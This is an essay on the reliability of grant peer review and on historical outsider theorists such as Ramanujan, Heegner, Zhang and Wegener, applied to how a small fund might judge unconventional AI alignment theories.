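For *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders. They published their predictions and methods before analysing the data. After dropping incomplete records and applications with too few comparable reviews, they had 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications, scored from 1 to 7.

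They estimated the reliability of a single review, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. The rest depends on who happened to read each one and on other circumstances. Reliability ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the four funders. Averaging several independent reviews improves it. If one review has reliability r, the average of k reviews has reliability

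kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The table applies this to a fund with one to three readers, using a value of 0.23, near the middle of the Norwegian range. The last column assumes scores follow a bell curve and that the fund supports the top tenth of proposals.

| Readers per proposal | Reliability of their average score | Chance that an equal number of new readers would also put a chosen proposal in the top tenth |
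|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.37 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.47 | 31% |

Drawing lots would give 10 per cent. One reader therefore does better than a lottery, but a different reader would not choose most of the same proposals. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that the funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

Hesselberg and colleagues found that adjusting for each reviewer's general strictness or leniency reduced disagreement by only about 1.5 per cent, so a fund can't fix the problem by correcting a strict reviewer's scores. Most of the disagreement came from how individual reviewers judged particular applications. The researchers recommended clearer criteria and more structured forms, but expected small gains. They also cited a review of the evidence on training reviewers, which had found only ten controlled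 trials and no method that clearly worked.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) reported an even worse result in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and found that 43 reviewers didn't agree about the quality of 25 applications in either their scores or their written comments. A review's outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research.

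In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, Elizabeth Pier explained that each reviewer was consistent in turning weaknesses into scores, but that reviewers differed in how they did it. Two fund managers could find the same three faults in a theory and give it a 4 and a 1. They would notice this only if they compared the faults as well as the scores.

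Reviewers sometimes agree closely. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among the experts who assessed proposals for a large European Union research programme, even before they met to discuss them. It attributes this partly to the proposals being generally strong.

### Whether specialists are harsher on new ideas

Funders usually choose a specialist for each proposal, so a low score may reflect the proposal or the choice of reviewer. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) separated these effects by assigning reviewers at random. They recruited 142 researchers at a leading US medical school and gave each of them 15 of 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them. They scored each proposal's likely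 impact from 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 scores.

A librarian assigned standard subject keywords to every proposal. The researchers measured how close each evaluator was to the subject by comparing these with the keywords on the evaluator's own papers. The closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones did. Because evaluators were matched with proposals at random, closeness itself must have caused the difference. The researchers attributed the lower scores to specialists noticing more faults.

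To measure novelty, the researchers counted how many pairs of keywords in a proposal had never appeared together in the medical literature. A straight-line estimate, using only the 689 scores for which they had enough information about the author, put the most novel proposal about 2.7 points below the least novel one. The drop came largely from the most novel fifth of proposals, but a little novelty raised scores.

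Specialists scored all work more harshly than other evaluators did, but they did not penalise novelty significantly more. Evaluators of all kinds marked down the most unusual work. A fund therefore can't protect an unconventional theory by sending it to a generalist, who would probably score it higher but miss more of its faults. The fund can avoid comparing a specialist's score for one theory with a generalist's score for another, since the choice of evaluator alone could account for a one-point difference.

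Boudreau and colleagues could not observe the proposals' true quality or assign novelty at random, though they adjusted for subject, length, and the author's publications and citations. The most novel proposals may have been worse on average. If so, one might expect evaluators to disagree more about them, since a few risky proposals should strike someone as excellent. But the scores for novel proposals were no more spread out than the rest, so either the proposals had no unusual upside or the evaluators couldn't see it.

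Keyword pairs are also a crude measure of novelty, because a theory that combined quantum mechanics with ethics would count as highly novel whether or not it made sense.

Reviewers seem to give more weight to a proposal's risks than to its strengths. In *Peer review*, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) gave reviewers made-up comments on a proposal and varied the risks and strengths the comments described. The risks predicted the reviewers' scores more strongly than the strengths did. Reviewers' own risk tolerance did not predict their scores, so a fund that recruits risk-tolerant reviewers may not get higher scores for risky proposals.

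Hesselberg and colleagues found about 15 per cent more disagreement among reviewers chosen for their expertise than among other reviewers, the opposite of what they had expected. They suggested that specialists notice questions on which informed people can reasonably differ, or that funders send specialists the most complicated applications. A theorist whose work one specialist has rejected can reasonably ask for a second specialist's opinion.

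### Whether comparing scores helps

Reviewers tend to converge when they meet, but separate panels can converge on different views. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) divided reviewers into four panels and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

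Reviewers' scores converged partly because they told each other what a given score should mean. The panels that spent longest on this converged most, although four panels are too few to establish a pattern. If a fund's three managers always end up agreeing, they may have learned each other's tastes, and their agreement doesn't show whether another fund's managers would choose the same theories.

According to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, some studies estimate that panel discussion moves only 10 to 13 per cent of proposals across the funding line.

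In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2021), Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues tested whether seeing other people's scores makes reviewers more negative. In two medical grant competitions, 369 evaluators assessed 97 proposals. Each evaluator scored a proposal, saw a range of invented scores attributed to other reviewers, and could then revise their own. Compared with evaluators who saw scores in line with their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45, on scales of eight or nine points.

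Part of this gap arises because evaluators who saw lower scores had often started high, so they had further to fall. Among proposals with middling scores, where evaluators could be shown either kind of score, the simplest comparison gives a fall of 0.63 for those shown lower scores and a rise of 0.56 for those shown higher ones. The gap widens again, to 0.91 against 0.51, when the researchers compare different reviews by the same person. Evaluators probably do respond more strongly to lower scores, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

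The effect on the average score is also small. Suppose two managers disagree about a theory and then see each other's scores. If the higher score falls by 0.76 and the lower one rises by 0.45, their average falls by less than 0.2 points, which would matter only for a theory close to the funding cutoff.

The evaluators' written reasons may matter more to a fund. When evaluators saw lower scores, 85 per cent of their comments were about the proposal's merits, and many described new weaknesses. When they saw higher scores, 74 per cent were about its merits, and more people said they were confident in their first judgement. Evaluators were thus more likely to re-examine a proposal after seeing lower scores. Lane and colleagues couldn't tell whether the new weaknesses were real. Their evaluators also never talked to each other, and a champion who can explain what a colleague missed might have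 more influence than an anonymous high score.

One easy precaution is to have every reader write down a score and a reason before seeing anyone else's. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's procedure doesn't require this.

### What became of rejected papers

None of these experiments shows whether reviewers were right. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014) came closer in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, which tracked 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three elite medical journals in 2003 and 2004. They counted later citations to each manuscript, including those that were rejected and then published elsewhere.

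The editors and reviewers generally judged well. Papers that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations than papers they rejected after review, and papers with low reviewer scores received fewer than papers with high scores. But the journals had rejected all of the 14 most cited papers. Editors had rejected 12 of those without review, according to a Chinese-language summary by the Chengdu Institute of Biology, *分析科学同行评审的有效性* (2015).

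The result doesn't show that editors were biased against outstanding work, because such journals reject nearly everything. A journal that accepted 6 per cent of manuscripts at random would reject all 14 of the most cited papers about 42 per cent of the time. The result does suggest that the editors' skill at recognising poor papers gave them little help in recognising the very best.

EASE's *Peer review effectiveness* (2016), a digest for science editors, uses the study to warn more generally that methods that raise the average quality of a journal's papers may also make it more likely to reject unconventional or outstanding work. A small fund that cares mostly about rare successes should worry about this more than a journal does.

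Other evidence is more favourable to reviewers. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that papers rejected by one journal received only about 40 per cent as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. Citations measure influence, though, so a correct idea gets none if nobody notices it.

Grant reviewers also appear to agree more on what to reject than on what to approve. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed about 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 per cent of the top-scoring ones. Much of that difference would appear by chance. If two people each approved a fifth of applications at random, the second would reject 80 per cent of those the first rejected and approve 20 per cent of those the first approved. The actual reviewers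 agreed only slightly more often than that.

### Lotteries, hidden names and single backers

If reviewers can identify weak proposals but can't rank the good ones, a funder could have them reject the weak ones and then choose among the rest at random. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018) describes this method, called a modified lottery. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer grants in roughly this way since 2013. Most applicants who answered a later survey found the method acceptable for those grants, but this doesn't show that it finds better research.

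The quality of the proposals a lottery selects depends on the screening before it. In the invented example of 200 grand theories, about 21 pass the first reading, and each has a 7.5 per cent chance of being valuable. Five chosen at random would include, on average, 0.4 valuable theories. Reviewers choosing five after a second reading would do better only if they could distinguish the valuable theories from the rest.

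A small fund might do better to choose by lottery which theories its readers study carefully. Reading all 21 theories carefully took about 860 hours in the example, and reading five would take about 200. The theories that lost the draw would form a fair comparison group, so some years later the fund could check whether the ones it read and supported had done any better. The obvious weakness is that people could improve their odds by submitting many theories, and a language model can write fifty in an afternoon. The fund would need to limit each person to one entry.

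Hiding applicants' names deals with a different problem. Boudreau and colleagues cite a study of NIH committees, which knew who the applicants were, where proposals that cited a committee member were more likely to win funding. Anonymous review should reduce that kind of advantage. It won't remove the dislike of novelty, which Boudreau and colleagues found in an experiment where evaluators didn't know the applicants' names. Anonymity is also hard to achieve in alignment, because a theorist's vocabulary often identifies them. And it hides the public record that LTFF's managers relied on when they couldn't judge a theory.

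The third remedy lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the others dislike. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, argue that averaging reviews works against novel ideas, which rarely get high scores from everyone. In the Villum Experiment programme, run by Denmark's Villum Foundation, reviewers don't see applicants' names, and each can secure funding for a favourite. Manifund's regrantors have a similar freedom, but their names are attached to their grants.

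Suppose a fund has three readers, each with a 20 per cent chance of championing a valuable grand theory and a 5 per cent chance of championing a worthless one. If the fund requires two champions, it supports 10 per cent of the valuable theories and one or two of the 198 worthless theories in the example. If it requires only one, it supports 49 per cent of the valuable theories and 28 of the worthless ones. Only 3.3 per cent of the theories it funds are then valuable, barely above the 3 per cent needed to justify a grant when a success is worth $2 million. Allowing each reader to approve one theory a year without a second champion would keep the cost down and make readers think harder about when to do so.

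The argument for single backers depends on good unusual ideas dividing opinion. Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators marked down the most novel proposals but didn't disagree more about them. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* looked at 227 biomedical grants and found no link between disagreement among reviewers and later citations. However, these grants were the 11 per cent of applications that had won funding on their average scores. A proposal that one reviewer loved and nine hated would probably not have been among them, so the study couldn't show what such proposals achieve.

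### Applicants who had already passed a filter

The applicants in these studies were nearly all professionals. In Lane and colleagues' first competition, most were faculty or research staff at US hospitals, and the second required a university appointment. Boudreau and colleagues' applicants were junior to the evaluators but had publications. Someone had already judged these applicants competent to do medical research, often several times, before reviewers saw their proposals.

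A fund that takes applications from anyone sees a much wider range of quality, which should make its first sort easier. Reviewers for one Norwegian funder disagreed by the fewest points of the four, but their reliability was also the lowest because the applications all got similar scores. Reliability should be higher when applications differ greatly. If the spread in quality doubled and reviewers made the same errors as before, the reliability of a single review would rise from 0.23 to 0.54. Two alignment researchers will probably agree that an incoherent document is incoherent, but they have more trouble agreeing on the few theories that survive the first sort.

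The wider range also changes what a penalty for novelty means. Trained medical researchers often combine topics in unusual ways because they know two fields, while strangers with a theory of everything often do so because they know neither. Marking down strange work from unknown authors may therefore be a sensible guess, but the medical studies can't show how often that guess would be wrong.

Mistakes are also easier to correct in medicine, because a rejected treatment may later succeed in a trial. Even a single case from alignment itself is therefore valuable evidence.

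### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

The best-documented case is Open Philanthropy's assessment of MIRI in 2016. MIRI's main programme, agent foundations, dealt with mathematical questions about idealised reasoners, such as how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved. Few academics worked on such questions, so Open Philanthropy couldn't simply ask what the field thought.

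Open Philanthropy had its technical advisers read a selection of MIRI's papers and commissioned outside academics to review some of them, later publishing the academics' reviews without their names. In its account of the grant, it compared the work to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the research programme had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it could support. It was less sure of the second conclusion because some advisers thought a version of the programme could be valuable.

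Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite doubting its theory. Its reasons included uncertainty about its own assessment and MIRI's record of getting people to take AI risk seriously. Habryka also doubted Alex Turner's theory when he made his first grant to Turner.

A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main new evidence was one very positive review of logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The reviewer, a machine-learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding, cared about AI safety and was rated highly by at least one of the foundation's close advisers. Most of the advisers' opinions still leaned towards scepticism, but the foundation now saw a better case that the research might prove extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that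 a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's whole approach.

In effect, Open Philanthropy let a single backer outweigh a sceptical majority. This was reasonable because it had explained why the reviewer's opinion was unusually informative, and had previously failed to find anyone comparable who was as enthusiastic. The method is easy to abuse. If each reviewer has a 5 per cent chance of endorsing a worthless theory, a funder who consults 20 of them has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one supporter. Before it consults anyone, a fund should decide whose opinion would change its mind, and it should count everyone who says no.

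Later events don't settle who was right. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $7.7 million in 2020, but the larger grants show only that the foundation's confidence grew, not that the theory worked. At the end of that year, MIRI reported that the research push it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and in 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities. But that push was mostly separate from the papers the reviewers had read in 2016, and MIRI had kept much of it private.

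A small fund couldn't afford a review on this scale for every applicant. It could instead ask two outside specialists to read one paper each, then publish their reviews if everyone involved consented. MIRI's supporters and critics could at least argue about the same reviews, while readers of LTFF's 2019 report never learned what MIRI's researchers thought of Zhu's three theorists.

### How alignment researchers judge one another

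Reviewers inside the field disagree as sharply as those outside it. In an essay on other people's research plans, Nate Soares of MIRI argued that most of them miss the central difficulty. He expects an AI system's abilities to improve suddenly at some point and spread to many new areas, while whatever kept its goals safe does not. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and asks whether each plan would still work afterwards.

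By that standard, he thought a plan to train truthful systems assumed the hard part was already solved, since nobody knows how to keep a system directed at truth or anything else. He expected the plan to elicit a system's latent knowledge to fail if the system's concepts suddenly became too strange to decode. He saw Eric Drexler's proposal to divide AI into separate narrow services as an attempt to avoid the problem. He welcomed research on the inner workings of AI models, but thought it was not ambitious enough to solve the problem alone.

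Soares wrote the essay as a series of imaginary conversations, and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the plans. The people in them include Evan Hubinger, who recommended grants for LTFF, and Richard Ngo, now a regrantor. In one, simplified versions of Ngo and another researcher, Rohin Shah, reply that Soares is far too confident that the sharp left turn will happen. If they are right, a plan that ignores it may still be good.

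Two respected readers could therefore reach opposite verdicts on an outsider's theory without either finding a mistake in it, because they disagree about what the problem is.

Soares treated John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis differently. He doubted it and guessed that part of it was wrong, but he praised it because it would help with the central problem if it succeeded on its own terms. A fund can ask its reviewers to make the same separation by estimating both the chance that the theory is right about what the problem is and the chance that the work succeeds if so. Suppose one reviewer answers 5 per cent and 20 per cent, and another answers 60 per cent and 20 per cent. They agree about the applicant's work, though their overall estimates of 1 per cent and 12 per cent would hide this, and the fund can spend its time on whether the theory is right about the problem.

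## Outsiders who turned out to be right, and those who did not

Nobody yet knows whether Soares or his critics are right about how hard alignment is. But some disputes over outsiders in mathematics and geology ended long ago, so we can compare what readers thought of each theory at the time with how it turned out.

### Ramanujan's letters

Srinivasa Ramanujan was a clerk at the Madras Port Trust. He had failed his college examinations and learned much of his mathematics from one English book, which listed 6,165 theorems with very short proofs. In November 1912 a professor at the Engineering College in Madras sent some of Ramanujan's results to M. J. M. Hill, a mathematician at University College London.

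Hill (1912) replied that Ramanujan had fallen into the "pitfalls" of divergent series, infinite sums that never settle on a finite total. Three of the series had infinite sums, but Ramanujan had given them finite values. One of his claims was

1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … = −1/12.

One way to get this value is to call the sum S and subtract 4S, placing its terms 4, 8, 12 and so on under every second term of S:

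S − 4S = 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …

When x is between 0 and 1, the series 1 − 2x + 3x² − 4x³ + … equals 1/(1 + x)². Putting x = 1 into that formula gives 1/4, so −3S = 1/4 and S = −1/12.

The ordinary rules for sums forbid this, because the same kind of manipulation produces contradictions. If T = 1 + 1 + 1 + …, removing the first term leaves the same series, so T − 1 = T. Hill was right by those rules. But Bernhard Riemann's 1859 work on the zeta function gives Ramanujan's series the same value, −1/12. A reader who remembered this might have wondered how a clerk in Madras had found it.

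Hill also complained that Ramanujan used symbols without explaining them and referred to a section 12 that didn't exist. He recommended a textbook and explained how to submit a paper to the London Mathematical Society. Hill couldn't study the results in detail, according to *Letter of M.J.M. Hill to C.L.T. Griffith*, a page by the Institute of Mathematical Sciences in Chennai. Still, Hill gave Ramanujan more specific criticism than the LTFF gave most of its rejected applicants.

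Other readers gave Ramanujan no feedback. IMSc's *Baker & Hobson* quotes the novelist C. P. Snow, who wrote that two eminent English mathematicians returned the manuscripts without comment. Later writers named them as H. F. Baker and E. W. Hobson. According to another IMSc page, neither man replied, and both later signed Ramanujan's nomination to the Royal Society.

Ramanujan wrote to G. H. Hardy in Cambridge on 16 January 1913. Hardy's obituary of him, *Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1887–1920*, includes the letter, parts of which would put off a hurried reader. Ramanujan said he was "striking out a new path" and that local mathematicians called his results "startling" but couldn't follow his "higher flights". He enclosed pages of theorems without proofs. But he also asked for advice and cited page 36 of a short book by Hardy, where Hardy described a question about prime numbers as unsolved.

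In Snow's account, quoted by IMSc, Hardy was at first "not only bored, but irritated". He suspected a fraud and went to give a lecture and play tennis, but the theorems kept bothering him. According to IMSc, he took them to his collaborator J. E. Littlewood after dinner, and the two soon decided that the author was a genius.

### What persuaded Hardy

Hardy (1940), in *Ramanujan*, went through fifteen of the formulas and recalled what he had made of each. He recognised one as a classical result and another from a 1907 paper. He was an expert on integrals and managed to prove two more, with more trouble than he had expected. The infinite series intrigued him more. One of them, which specialists already knew, was

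1 − 5(1/2)³ + 9((1·3)/(2·4))³ − 13((1·3·5)/(2·4·6))³ + … = 2/π.

Then came formulas that "defeated me completely", such as

1/(1 + e^(−2π)/(1 + e^(−4π)/(1 + …))) = (√((5 + √5)/2) − (√5 + 1)/2) · e^(2π/5).

Hardy decided that some theorems in Ramanujan's letter had to be true, because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. He also considered whether Ramanujan was passing off someone else's work. He compared the base rates of the two unlikely explanations and concluded that "great mathematicians are commoner than thieves or humbugs of such incredible skill".

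A reader who knew less than Hardy could have tested the formula by arithmetic. Both sides come to 0.998136, which would have taken well under an hour to find with a table of logarithms. In his second letter, which IMSc prints beneath Hill's, Ramanujan urged Hardy to make this kind of check and, if the results held, to accept that there might be some truth in the method behind them.

Such checks can also let a false claim pass. Ramanujan claimed that the coefficient of xⁿ in 1/(1 − 2x + 2x⁴ − 2x⁹ + …) is the whole number nearest to

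(1/4n)(cosh(π√n) − sinh(π√n)/(π√n)),

where cosh and sinh are standard functions built from powers of e. The formula gives the right number for every n from 1 to 10, but Hardy reported that the general claim is false. It is a good approximation, though not as close as Ramanujan thought. Hardy called it one of the most fruitful false statements Ramanujan ever made, because it led to their joint work on partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum.

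Ramanujan's work on primes was worse. He thought he had a formula that gave the number of primes below any given number with negligible error. In a later letter, *Hardy to Ramanujan*, Hardy went through the argument step by step, said which steps he accepted, and concluded that with so many gaps it was "no wonder that the result is wrong". He described the theory of primes as "full of pitfalls", the word Hill had used. But he saw no reason to doubt Ramanujan's work on continued fractions, such as the formula that came to 0.998136. Hardy judged each part separately, which is easier with a list of theorems than with a single grand theory.

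### How Ramanujan answered

Hardy wrote to the India Office in London on 3 February to ask how Ramanujan could come to Cambridge, according to IMSc's *Hardy's Reply dated February 8, 1913*. When he replied to Ramanujan five days later, he asked repeatedly for proofs.

Ramanujan didn't send Hardy his methods. He said he would only be misunderstood if he tried to explain them in one letter, and that he needed support to get a scholarship. When Hardy tried to reassure him that nobody would steal them, Ramanujan (1913) replied in *S. Ramanujan to G.H. Hardy* that he was "a little pained", that he wasn't afraid of theft, and that he had held back only because the method was so new. A fund manager who received these letters today could reasonably count them against him.

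Ramanujan's later conduct is much better evidence. In England he gradually learned what mathematicians mean by a proof, and Hardy thought his later papers read like those of a well-informed mathematician. Hardy also found him willing to give a straight answer to any question.

Ramanujan would have scored badly on knowledge of earlier work. About two-thirds of his best work in India repeated what others had found, by Hardy's estimate. He had seen only three or four good books, all in English, and had no teacher who knew the subject.

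Before Ramanujan left for England, the University of Madras gave him a research studentship of 75 rupees a month, or £60 a year, for two years. Gilbert Walker, the head of India's Meteorological Department and a former Cambridge lecturer in mathematics, had recommended it. Hardy thought that the same yearly sum for five years, starting earlier, and occasional contact with someone knowledgeable could have given the world another of its greatest mathematicians. The studentship was the kind of small grant that the Long-Term Future Fund later made.

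### Heegner's unread proof

Kurt Heegner published a proof that hardly anyone could follow, though most specialists would have liked its result to be true. Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way. This can fail if we also allow numbers such as 1 + √−5, because 6 then equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The result he proved, the modern version of a conjecture by Carl Friedrich Gauss, is that unique factorisation holds in exactly nine systems built from the square root of a negative number, the last of which uses √−163. By 1934 mathematicians had shown that there was at most one more. Goldfeld (1985) explains in *Gauss' Class Number Problem for Imaginary Quadratic Fields* that a tenth would have refuted the generalised Riemann hypothesis, one of the most important conjectures about primes.

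In *Diophantine analysis and modular forms*, Heegner (1952) claimed to prove that there was no tenth imaginary quadratic field with class number one. In *The life of Kurt Heegner*, Patterson describes him as a private scholar who worked on electronics and mathematics and never held a university post. Goldfeld calls him a high school teacher. Patterson says so little was known about Heegner that people told imaginative stories about him.

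Bruno Schoeneberg reviewed Heegner's *Diophantine analysis and modular forms* in 1954. He reported the result and added that he couldn't understand the proofs in several places. An American reviewer only stated what Heegner claimed to prove. In a 2011 review, Patterson found that neither earlier reviewer had made much effort to follow the argument.

People then began to repeat that Heegner's proof was wrong. Stark (2007), in *The Gauss Class-Number Problems*, recalls that participants at a 1963 conference in Boulder, Colorado, reaffirmed this. The usual explanation was that the proof relied on an unproved conjecture by Heinrich Weber, a nineteenth-century authority on the subject. Stark says this was "absolutely false". Heegner had used the conjecture elsewhere in the paper, but not in this proof. Anyone could have discovered that the objection was mistaken by asking which line of the proof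 depended on the conjecture, though answering would have taken some work.

Alan Baker and Harold Stark published separate proofs of the result in 1966 and 1967, and Stark's paper referred to Heegner's. Heegner had died in 1965. Bryan Birch, who had also heard that Heegner's 1952 paper was wrong, first read it in 1966. In *Heegner Points* (2004), Birch says it took him until the end of 1967 to decide that Heegner was right, because he had to read Weber first and his German wasn't good. He blames the paper's "amateurish and rather mystical style" and the lack of anyone by 1952 who knew Weber's book well enough to appreciate it.

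Specialists still disagree about how flawed Heegner's paper was. Goldfeld writes that it contained some mistakes and that Max Deuring filled a gap in the proof in 1968, while Stark has long doubted that there was a gap. Patterson thinks some of the early scepticism was justified. Heegner wrote tersely and relied on an older theory whose published proofs contained errors, so a careful reader had reason to worry about the foundations. But Patterson also suspects that leading German mathematicians would have worked harder for an established colleague than for "an eccentric outsider".

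The same paper also contained a result that was easier to check, about congruent numbers. These are the whole numbers that are areas of right-angled triangles whose sides are all whole numbers or fractions. For example, 5 is the area of a triangle with sides 3/2, 20/3 and 41/6. Heegner proved that every prime that leaves remainder 5 when divided by 8 is a congruent number, which went much further than earlier results. Birch says this part was clearly correct, yet mathematicians mostly ignored it. Someone who had checked it first would have had good reason to spend longer on the harder proof. The method behind it later became important in number theory, under the name of Heegner points.

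### De Branges and Zhang

Louis de Branges was a professor at Purdue University, but specialists doubted him because he had announced major results before that turned out to be wrong. In 1984 he circulated a book-length manuscript that claimed to prove the Bieberbach conjecture. The conjecture concerns functions

f(z) = z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + …

that never take the same value twice inside a circle of radius 1. It says that the size of each coefficient aₙ is at most n. In 68 years mathematicians had proved it only as far as a₆.

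De Branges had reduced the problem to a set of inequalities. His colleague Walter Gautschi tested them on a computer, and they held in every case he tried, enough to settle about the first thirty coefficients. Gautschi telephoned Richard Askey, an expert on the functions involved, who recognised the general inequality as one that he and George Gasper had proved in 1976. Few experts in the United States were willing to read the whole manuscript. De Branges took it to Leningrad that spring, where members of a seminar on the subject worked through it with him, confirmed the proof and helped to simplify it. One of them was Isaak Milin, whose conjecture de Branges had proved as part of the proof. The version published in 1985 is 16 pages long.

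De Branges has since claimed several times to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians haven't accepted his proofs. In 2000 Brian Conrey and Xian-Jin Li, a former student of his, published examples where conditions his approach had relied on do not hold. De Branges has continued to defend the approach and post revised versions. His success in 1984 was a good reason to read the later claims, as Alexander's argument for ruling thinkers in suggests, but it didn't make the proofs correct.

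Yitang Zhang had a doctorate and was a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, but he had published little and few specialists knew of him. In April 2013 he sent the *Annals of Mathematics* a proof that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes differ by less than 70 million. Nobody had proved this for any fixed number, however large. The journal accepted the paper about five weeks later.

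Zhang had picked an obstacle that every specialist knew about. In 2005 three mathematicians had shown that such a result would follow if someone could prove that primes are spread slightly more evenly among certain sequences than existing theorems guaranteed. Others had tried to prove this and failed. Zhang proved a restricted version and showed that it was enough. The referees already knew most of his tools, so they could concentrate on the new step. By the next year, other mathematicians had reduced his bound of 70 million to 246.

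### Wegener and continental drift

In 1912, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. His evidence included matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the theory for decades, particularly in the United States.

Critics of Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift had one very good objection. Wegener suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides might push the continents along, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that those forces were far too weak. Wegener was right that continents move but wrong about why. A careful reader in the 1920s could have accepted Jeffreys's calculation and still asked how else the same fossils had ended up on both sides of an ocean. Many geologists answered that land bridges had once joined the continents and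 later sunk, but that explanation had physical problems too.

Wegener predicted that Greenland was moving away from Europe, which surveyors could test by measuring longitude. Their readings seemed to show it moving by metres a year, and he took this as strong support for continental drift. The real movement is a few centimetres a year, too little for their instruments to detect, so the apparent confirmation was measurement error.

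The decisive evidence came from the sea floor in the 1960s. Molten rock records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the field occasionally reverses. Researchers on ships found matching magnetic stripes on either side of mid-ocean ridges, as expected if new rock were forming there and spreading outwards. By the end of the decade, most geologists accepted that continents move. Wegener had given his first lecture on the idea more than fifty years earlier and had died in 1930.

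Conceptual alignment research resembles Wegener's case more than Zhang's. A theory about systems that nobody has built can be right in its main claim, wrong about the mechanism and untestable with the instruments of its day. In 1915, neither careful reading nor funding could have settled whether Wegener was right, but a funder could have paid for work that separated his claim from his explanation, or for better measurements.

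### The failures

For every case like these, many other people were wrong. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences had seen so many perpetual motion machines and solutions to three classical problems of geometry, including the one Dudley's trisectors worked on, that it announced it would no longer examine them.

The best count comes from the Wolfskehl Prize of 100,000 marks, announced in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's last theorem. Entrants sent 621 attempts in the first year, and none was correct. A few submissions a month were still arriving in the 1970s, when one reviewer said that most relied on methods taught at school. Andrew Wiles, a professor at Princeton, won the prize in 1997.

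The 621 failed attempts to prove Fermat's last theorem show that a large prize can attract hundreds of entries without a single success. An alignment funder can't use them to estimate a base rate, because the theorem is unusually hard and the attempts weren't independent, since so many used the same elementary methods. If they had been independent draws from a large pool, the lack of any success would have put the base rate below about 0.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

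The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder offered to talk to people about their own theories of physics for $50 per 20 minutes, and described the experience in a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon*. Many of her callers were retired or close to retirement, often with a background in engineering. They had spent years on their ideas and were frustrated that nobody took an interest.

The people who called Hossenfelder mostly lacked mathematics. They had learned their physics from popular books and articles, and took the metaphors literally. Some built theories out of pictures, measuring angles that an illustrator had chosen for effect. Hossenfelder thought many of the ideas were raw versions of ones physicists were already pursuing, but the callers didn't know the research existed and couldn't have developed the ideas without years of study. She gave them keywords and reading, and told them nobody would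 take them seriously without equations. She said she had learned no new physics from the calls.

She also stopped thinking of her clients as crackpots. They wanted to understand nature, as she did, and had paid a specialist to tell them what was wrong, which a classic crank would hardly do. But people who pay for criticism may take it better than most. A small fund could offer 40 minutes of the same service, for about $100, to a theorist it was about to reject, and would learn how that person responds to a specific objection.

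### The cases side by side

The scores below are judgements made with hindsight. "Strong" means a competent reader at the time could have found good evidence of that sign.

| Case | Earlier work | Testable claims | Mathematical literacy | Response to criticism | Cost of checking | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramanujan, 1913 | Weak | Strong | Brilliant with formulas, weak on proof | Mixed at first, later strong | An evening to see his talent, years for every proof | Two months after Hill's reply |
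| Heegner, 1952 | Strong, but in an outdated style | Strong | Strong | Unclear | Over a year for Birch | About 15 years |
| De Branges, Bieberbach conjecture, 1984 | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | A seminar's work over some weeks | Months |
| De Branges, Riemann hypothesis | Strong | Strong | Strong | Disputed | High, with few willing readers | Not accepted |
| Zhang, 2013 | Strong | Strong | Strong | Hardly tested | Weeks for expert referees | About five weeks |
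| Wegener, 1912 | Strong on fossils and rocks | Mixed | Weak on the forces | Mixed; he revised his book but kept the faulty mechanism | Decades of ocean surveys | Over 50 years |

Heegner and Zhang look similar on the first three signs, but Heegner waited about 15 years for his proof to be accepted and Zhang waited five weeks. Zhang's readers already knew the methods he used, while Heegner's would have had to learn his from an old German textbook. An alignment theorist who uses unfamiliar mathematics faces the same obstacle as Heegner, whether or not the work is good.

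### The outsiders we never hear about

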